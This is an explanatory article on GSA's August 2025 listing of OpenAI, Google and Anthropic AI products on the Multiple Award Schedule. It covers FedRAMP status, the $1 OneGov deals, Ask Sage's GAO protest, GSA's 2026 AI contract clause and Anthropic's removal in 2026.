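# The August 2025 addition of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the US government's Multiple Award Schedule

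## What did GSA add to the Multiple Award Schedule in August 2025?

On 5 August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, announced that it had added three families of artificial intelligence products to the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS, or "the schedule"): OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three are assistants that answer questions, draft text and analyse documents. GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can use to buy products such as laptops, furniture and software. It does this mainly through the schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts with many sellers.

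GSA gave few details, and part of what it announced was not new, because ChatGPT had been on a schedule contract since June 2024. Carahsoft, a company that resells information technology to governments, held the contract that included OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

### How a schedule contract works

A seller and GSA first agree on a list of products, a ceiling price for each, and the terms of sale. GSA signs these contracts with many companies that sell similar things at different prices, which is why the schedule is called "multiple award". The catalogue had more than 25 million products and services, according to a desk reference for purchasing staff (GSA, 2019). GSA reports that sales through it came to over $52.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main body of US government purchasing rules, calls these contracts Federal Supply Schedules,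 an older name that lawyers still use.

The government spends nothing when GSA adds a product to the schedule, and the product can stay there for years without an order. Spending starts when an agency finds schedule sellers that offer what it needs and places an order. For orders above a small sum (now $15,000, according to the reference site PolicyRisk), the agency must first get quotes from at least three schedule sellers. It then orders directly from the company it picks, and that company bills the agency. The schedule price is a ceiling, so the agency can ask for a lower one.

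An agency buying on its own would have to run a competition, check that the price was fair and negotiate terms of use with the seller. For AI tools that would ordinarily take months, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). The schedule removes most of that negotiation, but it doesn't provide funding or establish whether the product is secure enough for the agency's data.

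### The announcement and its setting

In its release of 5 August, GSA presented the additions as a way to speed up the use of AI across government. Michael Rigas, its acting administrator, spoke of streamlining back-office work and improving services to the public. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, said that agencies would find everything from simple research assistants to applications built for one mission. He added that GSA was "focused on models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". At the end of the release, GSA invited other AI companies to seek a place on the schedule, provided they committed to responsible use and federal standards.

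CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025) quotes GSA's deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, as saying, "We want the maximum number of tools." GSA did not present the three companies as winners of a contest. The magazine also reported that the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had already shown interest in uses such as fraud detection, grant review and summaries of public comments on regulations. By late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current label for AI) offered products from xAI and Perplexity alongside those from the original three.

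Federal employees could use some of these models before August 2025. In March, GSA had given its own staff GSAi, a chatbot that used models from all three companies, as FedScoop noted in *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. OpenAI and Anthropic also already offered agencies their technology through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms. The schedule added a standard way for agencies to buy the three companies' own products.

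The timing followed from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, which called for more use of AI in government. The plan recommended an "AI procurement toolbox" managed by GSA, as Bloomberg Government explained in *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December* (2025). Gruenbaum's remark about ideological bias also came from the plan, under which AI bought by the government should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

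A second policy mattered at least as much for the value of a listing. In March 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to consolidate their purchases of common goods and services, and the administration was rewriting the FAR to match. Bloomberg Government reported that the planned change would require agencies to buy commercial products through governmentwide contracts, such as the schedules, where these were available. A company outside the catalogue would be at a disadvantage, however good its software was.

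GSA did not hire any of the companies by listing them, unlike the Defense Department, which had awarded AI contracts a month earlier. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made separate awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, as Washington Technology reported in *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The $200 million was a ceiling, so the companies might receive less. The office wanted them to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI software carries out a series of steps towards a goal, according to Constellation Research's *Frontier AI companies land Department of Defense deals*.

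### Which versions, and on whose contract

On 5 August GSA named only product families, without giving versions, contract numbers or prices. The best record of the background to the announcement comes from a dispute over the $1 offers that followed within days. Ask Sage, a small AI company, protested against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts. GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December 2025 without ruling on the prices, but its dismissal set out the history of the contract.

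GAO's OpenAI case, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), concerns ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. GSA added it to Carahsoft's schedule contract, number 47QSWA18D008F, through modification PS-0710 in June 2024, fourteen months before the announcement. GAO's Anthropic case, also titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), concerns Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's commercial version for large organisations, and Claude for Government, a separate application for sensitive government data. GSA added both to the same Carahsoft contract through modification PS-1133 in July 2025.

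So for two of the three families, 5 August was the date of the announcement, not of the addition. Neither GSA's release nor GAO's decisions mention a contract change made that day. The most likely explanation is that GSA, with a new Action Plan to support, announced together listings that had reached the catalogue at different times. This is an inference, however, and the release's wording is evidence against it, since GSA describes the "addition" of all three.

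It is harder to tell from the 5 August announcement which version of Gemini GSA meant. Ask Sage filed its protests on 15 August, six days before GSA announced its cheap Google offer, so there is no GAO decision on that offer. Other Google products were already on the schedule. Carahsoft added Google Cloud Platform, the company's rented computing service, to its schedule in June 2019, according to Carahsoft's *Google Government IT News* page. Google Workspace, the company's package of email and office software, was also on the schedule by April 2025, when GSA (2025) announced a temporary cut of 71% from its schedule price. "Gemini for Government" appeared only with the GSA (2025) announcement of 21 August, so it is unlikely to be what GSA meant on the 5th. GSA may have meant Gemini as a part of Google's cloud or office products, or some other version.

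When Gemini for Government went on sale, it was offered through the same contract as the others. The reseller, Carahsoft, directed agencies to contract 47QSWA18D008F in its purchase guide, *Google Cloud Gemini for Government Promotional Offer for U.S. Federal*.

GSA sorts schedule products by codes called Special Item Numbers. Carahsoft's price list covers several of these codes, including those for software, cloud services and IT professional services, according to a summary by Starbridge, a company that tracks government purchasing. The AI products belong to this information technology part of the schedule, but GSA did not give the exact code for any of them in its announcement, nor did GAO in its decisions.

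Carahsoft's contract runs from August 2018 to August 2028, with further option years, according to the company's page *Google Government Procurement Contracts*. It includes products from more than 300 companies. A software maker that sells through Carahsoft doesn't have to negotiate and administer its own schedule contract. The maker supplies Carahsoft, GSA modifies Carahsoft's contract to include the product, and an agency then orders from Carahsoft or, for some offers, from one of its authorised dealers.

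Ask Sage had been selling through the same Carahsoft contract since September 2024, and GAO treated it as a supplier to Carahsoft, not as a bidder for the contract. It therefore had no standing to argue that GSA had exceeded the contract's scope. OpenAI and Anthropic were also suppliers under this contract. GSA's agreement was with Carahsoft, as Washington Technology pointed out in *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025).

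For OpenAI and Anthropic, the GAO decisions show that the addition consisted of new lines on a reseller's existing price list. Much of the early coverage gave a different impression. FedScoop's headline said the three companies had landed a GSA contract, and the Washington Examiner, in *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, wrote that GSA had approved long-term contracts with them. In November 2026 GSA was still telling agencies to contact a reseller for all three products, although by then Anthropic told public-sector customers that they could also buy from it directly.

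### Who could buy

Any federal agency could order from the schedule, and Bloomberg Government later described the three tools as available to all federal agencies and offices. Some reports mentioned only civilian agencies, perhaps because the Defense Department had just made its own awards.

State and local governments could buy too, because Congress opened the information technology part of the schedule to them in the E-Government Act of 2002, as Carahsoft explains on its *GSA Multiple Award Schedule Contract (MAS)* page. In California, state offices, local governments and schools can buy indirectly, through a state schedule that builds on Carahsoft's federal contract. This wider eligibility applied to the ordinary listing, while the $1 and $0.47 offers that came later in August were for federal bodies.

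### The listed prices

GSA published no prices on 5 August. The next day, a GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT Enterprise had been on the schedule at $191 per user per year.

The federal ceiling was well below what some local governments paid or were quoted at about the same time. In June 2025 Orange County, Florida, bought 500 seats of ChatGPT Enterprise through Carahsoft, on a different contract, at $348 each, according to *Orange County M00000118487* (2025), a purchase record on Govly, a site that collects such awards. In October the County of Kauai in Hawaii asked for 150 seats, and three of the bids in its *Bid Tabulation Matrix* (2025) ran from $387.66 to $397 a seat. The federal ceiling was about 45% below Orange County's price and about half of the three Kauai bids.

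The comparison is rough because the seats may not have included the same number of credits. Each Orange County seat came with 1,000 "advanced model units", which are credits for the more demanding features, and Kauai asked for 500 per seat. The GSA spokesperson did not say how many credits, if any, the $191 covered, so part of the price difference may reflect fewer credits rather than a better deal.

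There is no comparable figure for Claude. In its statement, *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude*, Anthropic mentioned pre-negotiated pricing and promised to work on "unique pricing" for federal teams, but gave no number. *GSA OneGov Initiative*, Carahsoft's flyer for the later offer, lists the $1 price but no regular price. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's 2026 list of standard prices, which gives $60 per seat per month ($720 a year) for Claude for Government and $20 per seat per month plus a usage charge for Claude Enterprise. These prices do not show what Carahsoft's contract allowed it to charge in August 2025.

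Even less is known about Gemini, because it is unclear which product was listed. Carahsoft told agencies that they would have to renew at a per-user price after the promotional period, but did not state the price. FedScoop reported that the listing would give governments access to the three products more cheaply. The $191 figure for ChatGPT lends that some support, but GSA has not given outsiders a schedule price for Claude or Gemini that they could use to check it.

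## What had been checked and agreed before an agency could buy?

News reports in August 2025 said that GSA had "cleared" the three companies or put them on a list of "approved" vendors. Those words conflated four separate things: GSA's acceptance of a seller and its prices, some testing that GSA officials mentioned to reporters, a FedRAMP security assessment, and the buying agency's own decision to run the software. GSA had accepted the seller and its prices before a product appeared in the catalogue. Each agency that wanted to buy still had to decide whether to run the software.

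### Four meanings of "approved"

GSA's contracting officers decide which companies may sell through the schedule, based on whether a company can do what it promises and whether its prices are fair and reasonable. For ChatGPT and Claude, the seller was Carahsoft. GSA's judgement that a ChatGPT seat is fairly priced does not show whether ChatGPT gives correct answers or keeps data safe.

GSA officials went further when speaking to reporters, saying that they had vetted the systems for performance and security and that individual agencies would handle enforcement, according to CDO Magazine. The vetting is the least documented of the four, because GSA's release of 5 August did not describe any tests, pass marks or results. GSA had some experience from its own GSAi chatbot, but using the chatbot did not in itself amount to an evaluation.

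FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services, is much better documented. GSA (2025) describes its approach as standardised and reusable, meaning that many agencies can rely on one assessment. Services are assessed at a Low, Moderate or High level, depending on how much harm a breach could do. In 2026 FedRAMP was moving from levels to classes, according to the FedScoop article *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). Class B is comparable to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High, while Class A is a new entry level below them. Under a faster process called FedRAMP 20x, companies demonstrate their protections through measured "Key Security Indicators" instead of written descriptions.

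A FedRAMP assessment covers the cloud service, not the AI model running in it, so an agency can't use FedRAMP status as evidence that a model is accurate or politically neutral. Anthropic makes this distinction between service and model in its answers to public-sector customers, where it calls models "software components".

The last decision is the authority to operate (ATO), in which an official at the buying agency formally accepts the risk of running a system there. The official can start from the FedRAMP evidence but must also consider the agency's own data and purposes. On its *Buy SI* page, GSA advises agencies to reuse another agency's ATO to save money. GSA also requires cloud providers to have FedRAMP authorization or be "in the process of obtaining" it, so an agency may be able to buy a product before FedRAMP has finished assessing it.

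### The security status of each product

FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking FedRAMP accreditation at the time of the listing. A week later, Engadget's *Anthropic offers its Claude AI model to the federal government for $1* described Claude for Government as supporting FedRAMP High work. Both reports may be right. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government* page, the product runs in a dedicated environment inside the FedRAMP High boundary of Palantir, a data-analysis company. If that arrangement already existed in August 2025, Anthropic could offer a FedRAMP High product without its own authorization.

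| Product | August 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI was seeking accreditation | FedRAMP 20x pilot certification, Class C (about Moderate) |
| Gemini | Unclear, because GSA did not say which Gemini product it meant | Gemini for Government: FedRAMP 20x pilot certification, Class B (about Low) |
| Claude for Enterprise | Probably not authorized, judging by its status in July 2026 | Not authorized in July 2026; an unnamed Anthropic product was in the 20x process in November |
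| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | FedRAMP High, inside Palantir's boundary |

ChatGPT Enterprise reached FedRAMP's Moderate level nearly nine months after the announcement. On 25 August 2025, GSA said that FedRAMP would prioritize AI services. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list, noting that the product guaranteed data separation and protection. OpenAI (2026) announced the authorization on 27 April 2026, adding that use remained "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions".

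The authorized version of a product can also have fewer features than the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that the FedRAMP versions do not at first include every commercial feature. In July 2026, Claude for Government still lacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic later added it, and the command-line version was in early access when the company published *Claude for Government is now generally available*.

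Before the listing, Anthropic had also announced that agencies could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku for FedRAMP High work through Amazon's Bedrock service. An agency that did so relied on Amazon's authorization and was not buying either of the two Claude products on Carahsoft's price list.

Buyers could easily miss the difference between those two products, because Carahsoft's guide to the $1 offer mentioned FedRAMP High and both versions of Claude in a single sentence, as if the authorization might cover both. In July 2026, Anthropic told customers plainly that Claude Enterprise "is not FedRAMP authorized", but said an outside assessor had found it fit for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Anthropic shares the assessor's letter only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the letter does not replace a FedRAMP authorization.

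In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page offered agencies Claude Enterprise and did not mention Claude for Government. This would fit GSA's "in the process" rule if Claude Enterprise is the Anthropic product that FedRAMP was then assessing. FedRAMP listed that product as "Not yet certified", with no authorization-to-operate letters from any agency.

### From listing to order

Suppose an agency wants software to summarise public comments on a proposed regulation. GSA advises it to start with the problem rather than a vendor, check whether its existing tools or cloud platforms already include something suitable, and then try the software with a small group of users. GSA also tells agencies to involve the officials responsible for information technology, AI, data, security and privacy, and to find out where the software stores data and who can see it.

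The agency next follows the FAR's rules for schedule orders, long set out in subpart 8.4. For orders above $15,000, it must compare three sellers, and as the sum grows it must seek quotes more widely and keep fuller records. If it will accept only ChatGPT, it must explain in writing why no other product would do. GSA's FAQ says the ordering rules also apply to deals made under OneGov, its strategy of negotiating one government-wide deal with each technology maker.

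The competition rules do little to restrict a $1 order, which is far below the threshold. They matter more when the agency renews at an ordinary price, and by then its staff may be used to one product. The security requirements apply at any price. Before anyone enters government data, the agency's security staff must review any available FedRAMP material, and a senior official must grant an ATO or extend an existing one.

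The agency places the order and starts using the product only after this. When it announced the Claude offer, GSA (2025) explained that executive agencies order through the schedule, while courts and congressional offices use their own contracts. Executive agencies could get that offer only through Carahsoft's schedule contract. GSA also recommends setting usage limits and reviewing consumption reports, because AI service costs can rise quickly.

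### Data use and "ideological bias"

GSA did not disclose the contract terms in August 2025. Anthropic said its terms complied with federal acquisition regulations but did not list those terms. The announcements therefore leave unclear what terms Carahsoft's contract itself contained on using agency data to train AI models.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies to write AI contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. This government-wide policy, memorandum M-25-22, applied to new solicitations from that autumn, but Carahsoft's contract dated from 2018.

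GSA was more open about its political preference. Gruenbaum's remark about ideological bias reflected both the Action Plan and a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it should be politically neutral, without favouring what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

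OMB issued its guidance on the order in December 2025, four months after the listing. It told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model descriptions. On 5 August, agencies had the order but no agreed way to judge whether ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude met it. Gruenbaum's remark therefore seems to describe what GSA wanted rather than the result of a test.

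### GSA's contract clause for AI

In 2026 GSA tried to turn these scattered policies into standard contract language. On 6 March it published draft clause 552.239-7001 for the schedule. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to insert the clause into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

Contractors objected to the draft clause's breadth, its ban on foreign components and the licence it gave the government, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026). The licence would have let agencies use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Another provision would have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of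 AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April.

On 17 June, GSA published a narrower version focused on protecting data in large language models, the kind of AI behind all three assistants. The agency said in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that it wanted more feedback before acting because of "the complexity of the issue". GSA had dropped the sweeping licence and added protection for trade secrets, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It had also removed the rule against refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

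The June draft addressed data rights, which the 2025 announcements had left open. The government would own its data, and contractors could not use it to train models or for other commercial purposes, according to a summary by PubK Group. The law firm Alston & Bird explained that "Government Data" meant both what officials typed into a model and what the model produced in reply.

GSA received more than 75 comments on this version. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for clearer scope and a phased start. Commenters disagreed most sharply over who should be responsible for a model that one company makes and another supplies. Nvidia, the chip maker, argued that a company which publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data and could not carry out the duties. Palantir argued that a platform provider should not be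 responsible for another company's model, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Both companies' comments appear in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA could not fully satisfy both companies because they wanted the responsibility to fall on different parties.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and similar tools that handle government data, but not a contractor's internal use of AI. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, set out the main duties:

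- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- It has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse.
- It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and must pass duties on to those that handle government data.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use at any time.
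- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking.

GSA only partly addressed Nvidia's objection. Contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose code and training data are public. But this exemption does not cover models for which only the trained parameters are public. Palantir's problem largely remains, since the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause.

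The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has almost disappeared, although contractors must still supply related documents on request. The clause instead requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. That wording closely follows the executive order's principle on truthfulness, so GSA kept much of that principle but removed most of the explicit language on neutrality. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that the final form left "less opportunity for political weaponization". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could still reject a company by calling its model's output "ideological". A GSA spokesperson said the agency made the changes to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify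 the contractor's obligations and make the clause more workable for commercial companies.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to include it in a schedule update on 6 November. According to Inside Government Contracts, GSA can make such updates through a "mass modification", which changes the terms of all schedule contracts at once. In Carahsoft's contract, the clause would make the reseller responsible to the government for products it neither designs nor trains. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably count as Carahsoft's subcontractors, because the definition includes any supplier that handles government data under the contract. GSA must still put the clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, and by October it had not set a date.

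## How did the listing lead to the $1 and $0.47 deals?

The schedule gave agencies a contract to order from, and by 21 August 2025 GSA had used its OneGov strategy to arrange temporary prices of $1 or less for all three companies' products.

### One buyer, one price

When GSA launched OneGov on 29 April 2025, agencies mostly bought software separately and through resellers. *Launching the OneGov Strategy, for IT* says this limited GSA's view of what the government was buying, complicated invoicing and left gaps in accountability. Agencies were also paying widely different prices for identical products, according to GSA's *OneGov IT* page.

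Through OneGov, GSA negotiated as if the government were a single customer and dealt directly with software makers where it could. Every agency can use the resulting price, but each still decides whether to buy and places its own order. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that by early August GSA had arranged discounts with Oracle, Elastic, Google, Adobe, Salesforce and Docusign. Most OneGov discounts are a percentage off the normal price. With the AI companies, GSA agreed on a flat price for a whole agency, so the bill didn't depend on how many people used the product.

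### How GSA changed the price

GSA revised the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract instead of signing new contracts for ChatGPT and Claude. It introduced the $1 price for ChatGPT through modification PS-1153, according to GAO's OpenAI decision, and the $1 price for Claude through modification PS-1178, according to GAO's Anthropic decision. An agency then ordered a special promotional item from Carahsoft. The item for ChatGPT had the product code CHATGPTENTBASE-FED.

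Without the listing, GSA would have had to get each product onto a contract before it could discount the price. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* likewise says that the $1 offer built on the previous week's listing, which had "streamlined procurement".

The AI Action Plan of 23 July explains the timing better than the listing does, since ChatGPT had already been on the schedule for fourteen months at its ordinary price. GSA cited the plan in all three announcements. GSA and the companies had probably begun negotiating before the listing was announced on 5 August. Anthropic was already promising "unique pricing" that day, and OpenAI's deal came the next day.

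Google's Gemini for Government probably had no earlier schedule price to cut, because GSA presented it as a new package. Carahsoft sold the package as a promotional item on the same contract.

### The terms compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2025 | 6 August | 12 August | 21 August |
| Product | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Gemini for Government |
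| Price | $1 per agency | $1 per agency | $0.47 per agency |
| Buyers | Federal bodies, with the emphasis on the executive branch | Civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts | All federal agencies |
| End date | 30 September 2026 | 10 August 2026, later moved to 30 September | 30 September 2026 |
| Limits on use | Unlimited advanced features for 60 days only | Haiku and Sonnet models only | 1,000 users as standard, more at no cost |
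| Training and support | Introductory courses and a user community; further help at extra cost | Technical support | No training programme announced |

GSA and the companies described the offers as lasting one year, but Carahsoft's purchase guides listed fixed end dates. According to Carahsoft, the $1 price for ChatGPT would end on 30 September 2026, even for an agency that ordered it that spring. GSA (2025) announced that the Gemini offer was "valid through 2026", while Carahsoft gave the same September date. GSA may have meant the 2026 fiscal year, which ended that day.

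According to Carahsoft, agencies got unlimited use of ChatGPT's advanced models for the first 60 days. GSA's announcement had promised this for "an additional 60 day period", which sounds like two extra months at the end of the year. After the 60 days, an agency that wanted more could buy packs of credits. Carahsoft also sold a dedicated OpenAI manager, structured training and longer programmes run by the consultancies Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, at prices that rose with the number of users. The basic subscription had no "true-up", the charge a software seller makes when a customer has added users during the year, so an agency could open ChatGPT to more of its staff without a larger subscription bill.

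GSA promised that the Claude offer would include "frontier models with continuous updates", meaning the most advanced ones, but Carahsoft limited it to Haiku and Sonnet. This left out Opus, Anthropic's most capable line at the time. GSA had also negotiated the offer for Congress and the courts, subject to their approval, but it did not cover the Defense Department.

OpenAI's offer may have been almost as broad. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) mentions only the executive branch, but Carahsoft accepted orders from any "body of the United States Federal Government".

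Google offered the widest range of tools. Its package included a search engine for an agency's own data, image and video generation, the note-taking tool NotebookLM, and ready-made AI agents for research. Employees could also build their own agents.

### "Per agency" or "per user"?

GSA listed the price of Claude as "$1 Per Agency" in its August 2025 announcement. A year later, GSA was advertising Claude at "$1 per User" on its OneGov page, but still listed ChatGPT at "$1 per Agency".

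The price in the 2025 deal was per agency. Carahsoft, which took the orders, wrote "Price per organization" in its original guide to the offer and kept those words when it later extended the end date. By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the offer differently, as "$1/month" for Claude for Government only. The terms may have changed by then, or GSA and Anthropic may have described them loosely.

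An agency with 1,000 users would pay either $1 or $1,000 in total, depending on which reading is correct. Both amounts are far below the $720,000 that 1,000 seats of Claude for Government would cost for a year at Anthropic's 2026 list price.

### What 1,000 users would cost

A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that at ChatGPT's listed price of $191 per user, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, and one with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000. Under the deal, either agency would have paid $1.

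An agency saved the full $191,000 only if it would otherwise have bought 1,000 seats at the full schedule price. Many would probably have bought fewer, or none, and so saved less. In Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, spoke of agencies that had had only "early, light contact" with some of these technologies. The example also leaves out credits, extra training and the staff time needed to approve and run the system.

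### Why GSA and the companies wanted the deals

GSA's announcements mainly cited productivity and the President's AI policy. Its officials later gave a more practical reason, that agencies wanted to try the tools before making a long purchase. Nextgov's *Agencies are prioritizing flexibility and cost savings in AI purchases* (2026) quotes a GSA official, Hale, who said agencies liked having several products to test so that they did not commit to one too early. Prices of $1 or less per product let an agency try all three.

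The companies said they wanted more civil servants to use their products. OpenAI argued that AI would reduce time spent on paperwork, and cited a pilot in Pennsylvania in which state employees saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. OpenAI did not explain how the state had measured this. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* quotes a statement in which Anthropic talked of "removing cost barriers".

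Google was the most open about a continuing business relationship. Karen Dahut, who runs its public-sector division, called the company a "long-term, strategic partner". *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025) states that agencies could combine the package with Google's other cloud services and buy further security products at a discount.

None of the three companies said it expected to earn the money back later. But OpenAI also offered paid extras, and Google's Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price, so at least those two companies had an obvious commercial reason to offer a cheap first year.

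### Ask Sage's protest

Ask Sage, the small AI company that sold through the same Carahsoft contract, thought the deals were unlawful. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests with GAO against the OpenAI deal (B-423826) and the Anthropic deal (B-423827). After GSA announced the Google deal, Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, said the company had challenged that one too, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). GAO does not appear to have published a decision on the third protest.

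Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, had a commercial interest in the outcome because his company would struggle to compete with products that cost $1, but some of his objections were well founded.

Ask Sage argued that the FAR requires the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market. It put the usual price of an AI platform at $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240,000 to $420,000 a year for 1,000 users (Bell, 2025, *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*). This argument is weakened because the test of a "reasonable" price in federal contracting mainly protects the government against paying too much. Chaillan himself accepted that the government may negotiate volume discounts. Still, GSA says that it checks whether OneGov prices reflect "real market conditions" and commercial practices, and it is hard to see how $1 for a whole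 agency does so.

Chaillan complained to Washington Technology that the deals lasted only a year and left it unclear what would follow. GSA had indeed announced no prices for later years. Ask Sage argued that agencies would come to depend on the products, weakening future competition, which the Competition in Contracting Act protects.

GSA denies on its OneGov page that the strategy creates lock-in. Agencies remain free to choose other products, and they must follow the schedule's ordering rules each time they buy. The ChatGPT subscription also did not renew automatically, so agencies had no legal duty to keep it, although moving staff to another product could still be difficult. But GSA officials said in 2025 that they were working on ways to keep costs from rising gradually after short-term deals, and some later OneGov agreements ran for 18 months instead of a year, MeriTalk reported.

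The claim on GSA's page that OneGov agreements result from "competitive, FAR-based processes" is less convincing. GSA introduced the $1 prices by modifying one reseller's contract, and GAO's decisions mention no competition between AI companies for those modifications.

Ask Sage complained that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal security authorization, which was true in August 2025. Carahsoft described the product as a "FedRAMP-authorized AI platform" in its undated purchase guide, but may have added the phrase after OpenAI announced the authorization in April 2026.

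Ask Sage's complaint was only partly right about Anthropic. Claude for Enterprise lacked authorization, but the $1 offer also included Claude for Government, which supported work at FedRAMP's High level and could handle controlled unclassified information. The complaint was stronger on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. In July 2026 Anthropic was still telling customers that they could process ITAR data only through Amazon's Bedrock service, which was not part of the $1 offer.

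These gaps limited how agencies could use the products, but they did not clearly make the offers unlawful. GSA accepts cloud providers that are still seeking FedRAMP authorization, and each agency must decide whether a product is secure enough for its data. An office that only wanted help with public documents might not have needed the missing approvals.

Ask Sage was right that putting these deals on Carahsoft's contract was inconsistent with GSA's promise under OneGov to deal directly with software makers. GSA explains on its OneGov page that it is running many early offers through resellers during "an intentional transition period". Departing from OneGov is not in itself grounds for a complaint to GAO, because OneGov is a strategy and GAO hears complaints about violations of procurement laws and regulations.

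### How the case ended

GAO was due to decide by 24 November 2025 but ruled on 18 December, probably because of the long government shutdown that autumn. It dismissed both protests without examining any of these arguments.

GSA had argued in its request for dismissal that Ask Sage was challenging a change to an existing contract, which is a matter of contract administration that GAO does not normally review. It had not defended the prices. Ask Sage conceded that it wanted to undo the change, but tried to use an exception that lets GAO review a modification if it goes beyond the scope of the original contract. The exception exists because the government should have held a new competition for the extra work.

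GAO refused to consider whether the exception applied. Only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can raise that argument, but Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. Ask Sage replied that being a supplier put it "in the same competitive channel" as OpenAI and Anthropic. GAO accepted that Ask Sage might lose sales but held that a supplier's losses did not give it the right to protest.

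The ruling makes it difficult for other AI companies that sell through Carahsoft to challenge such a discount at GAO, even if they lose customers to it. It also doesn't decide whether a $1 price complies with the FAR. Chaillan said that GSA had avoided proper competition through "exploitative loopholes" and predicted that the deals would waste billions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

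## What became of the listings and the deals?

GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protests, so the $1 deals stayed in force. GSA ended Anthropic's deal ten weeks later on President Trump's orders.

### Anthropic's removal

On 27 February 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". The same day, GSA said it was removing Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi, the platform where agencies try out AI models. Its administrator, Edward Forst, spoke of "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". Gruenbaum said the OneGov deal was over too, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*.

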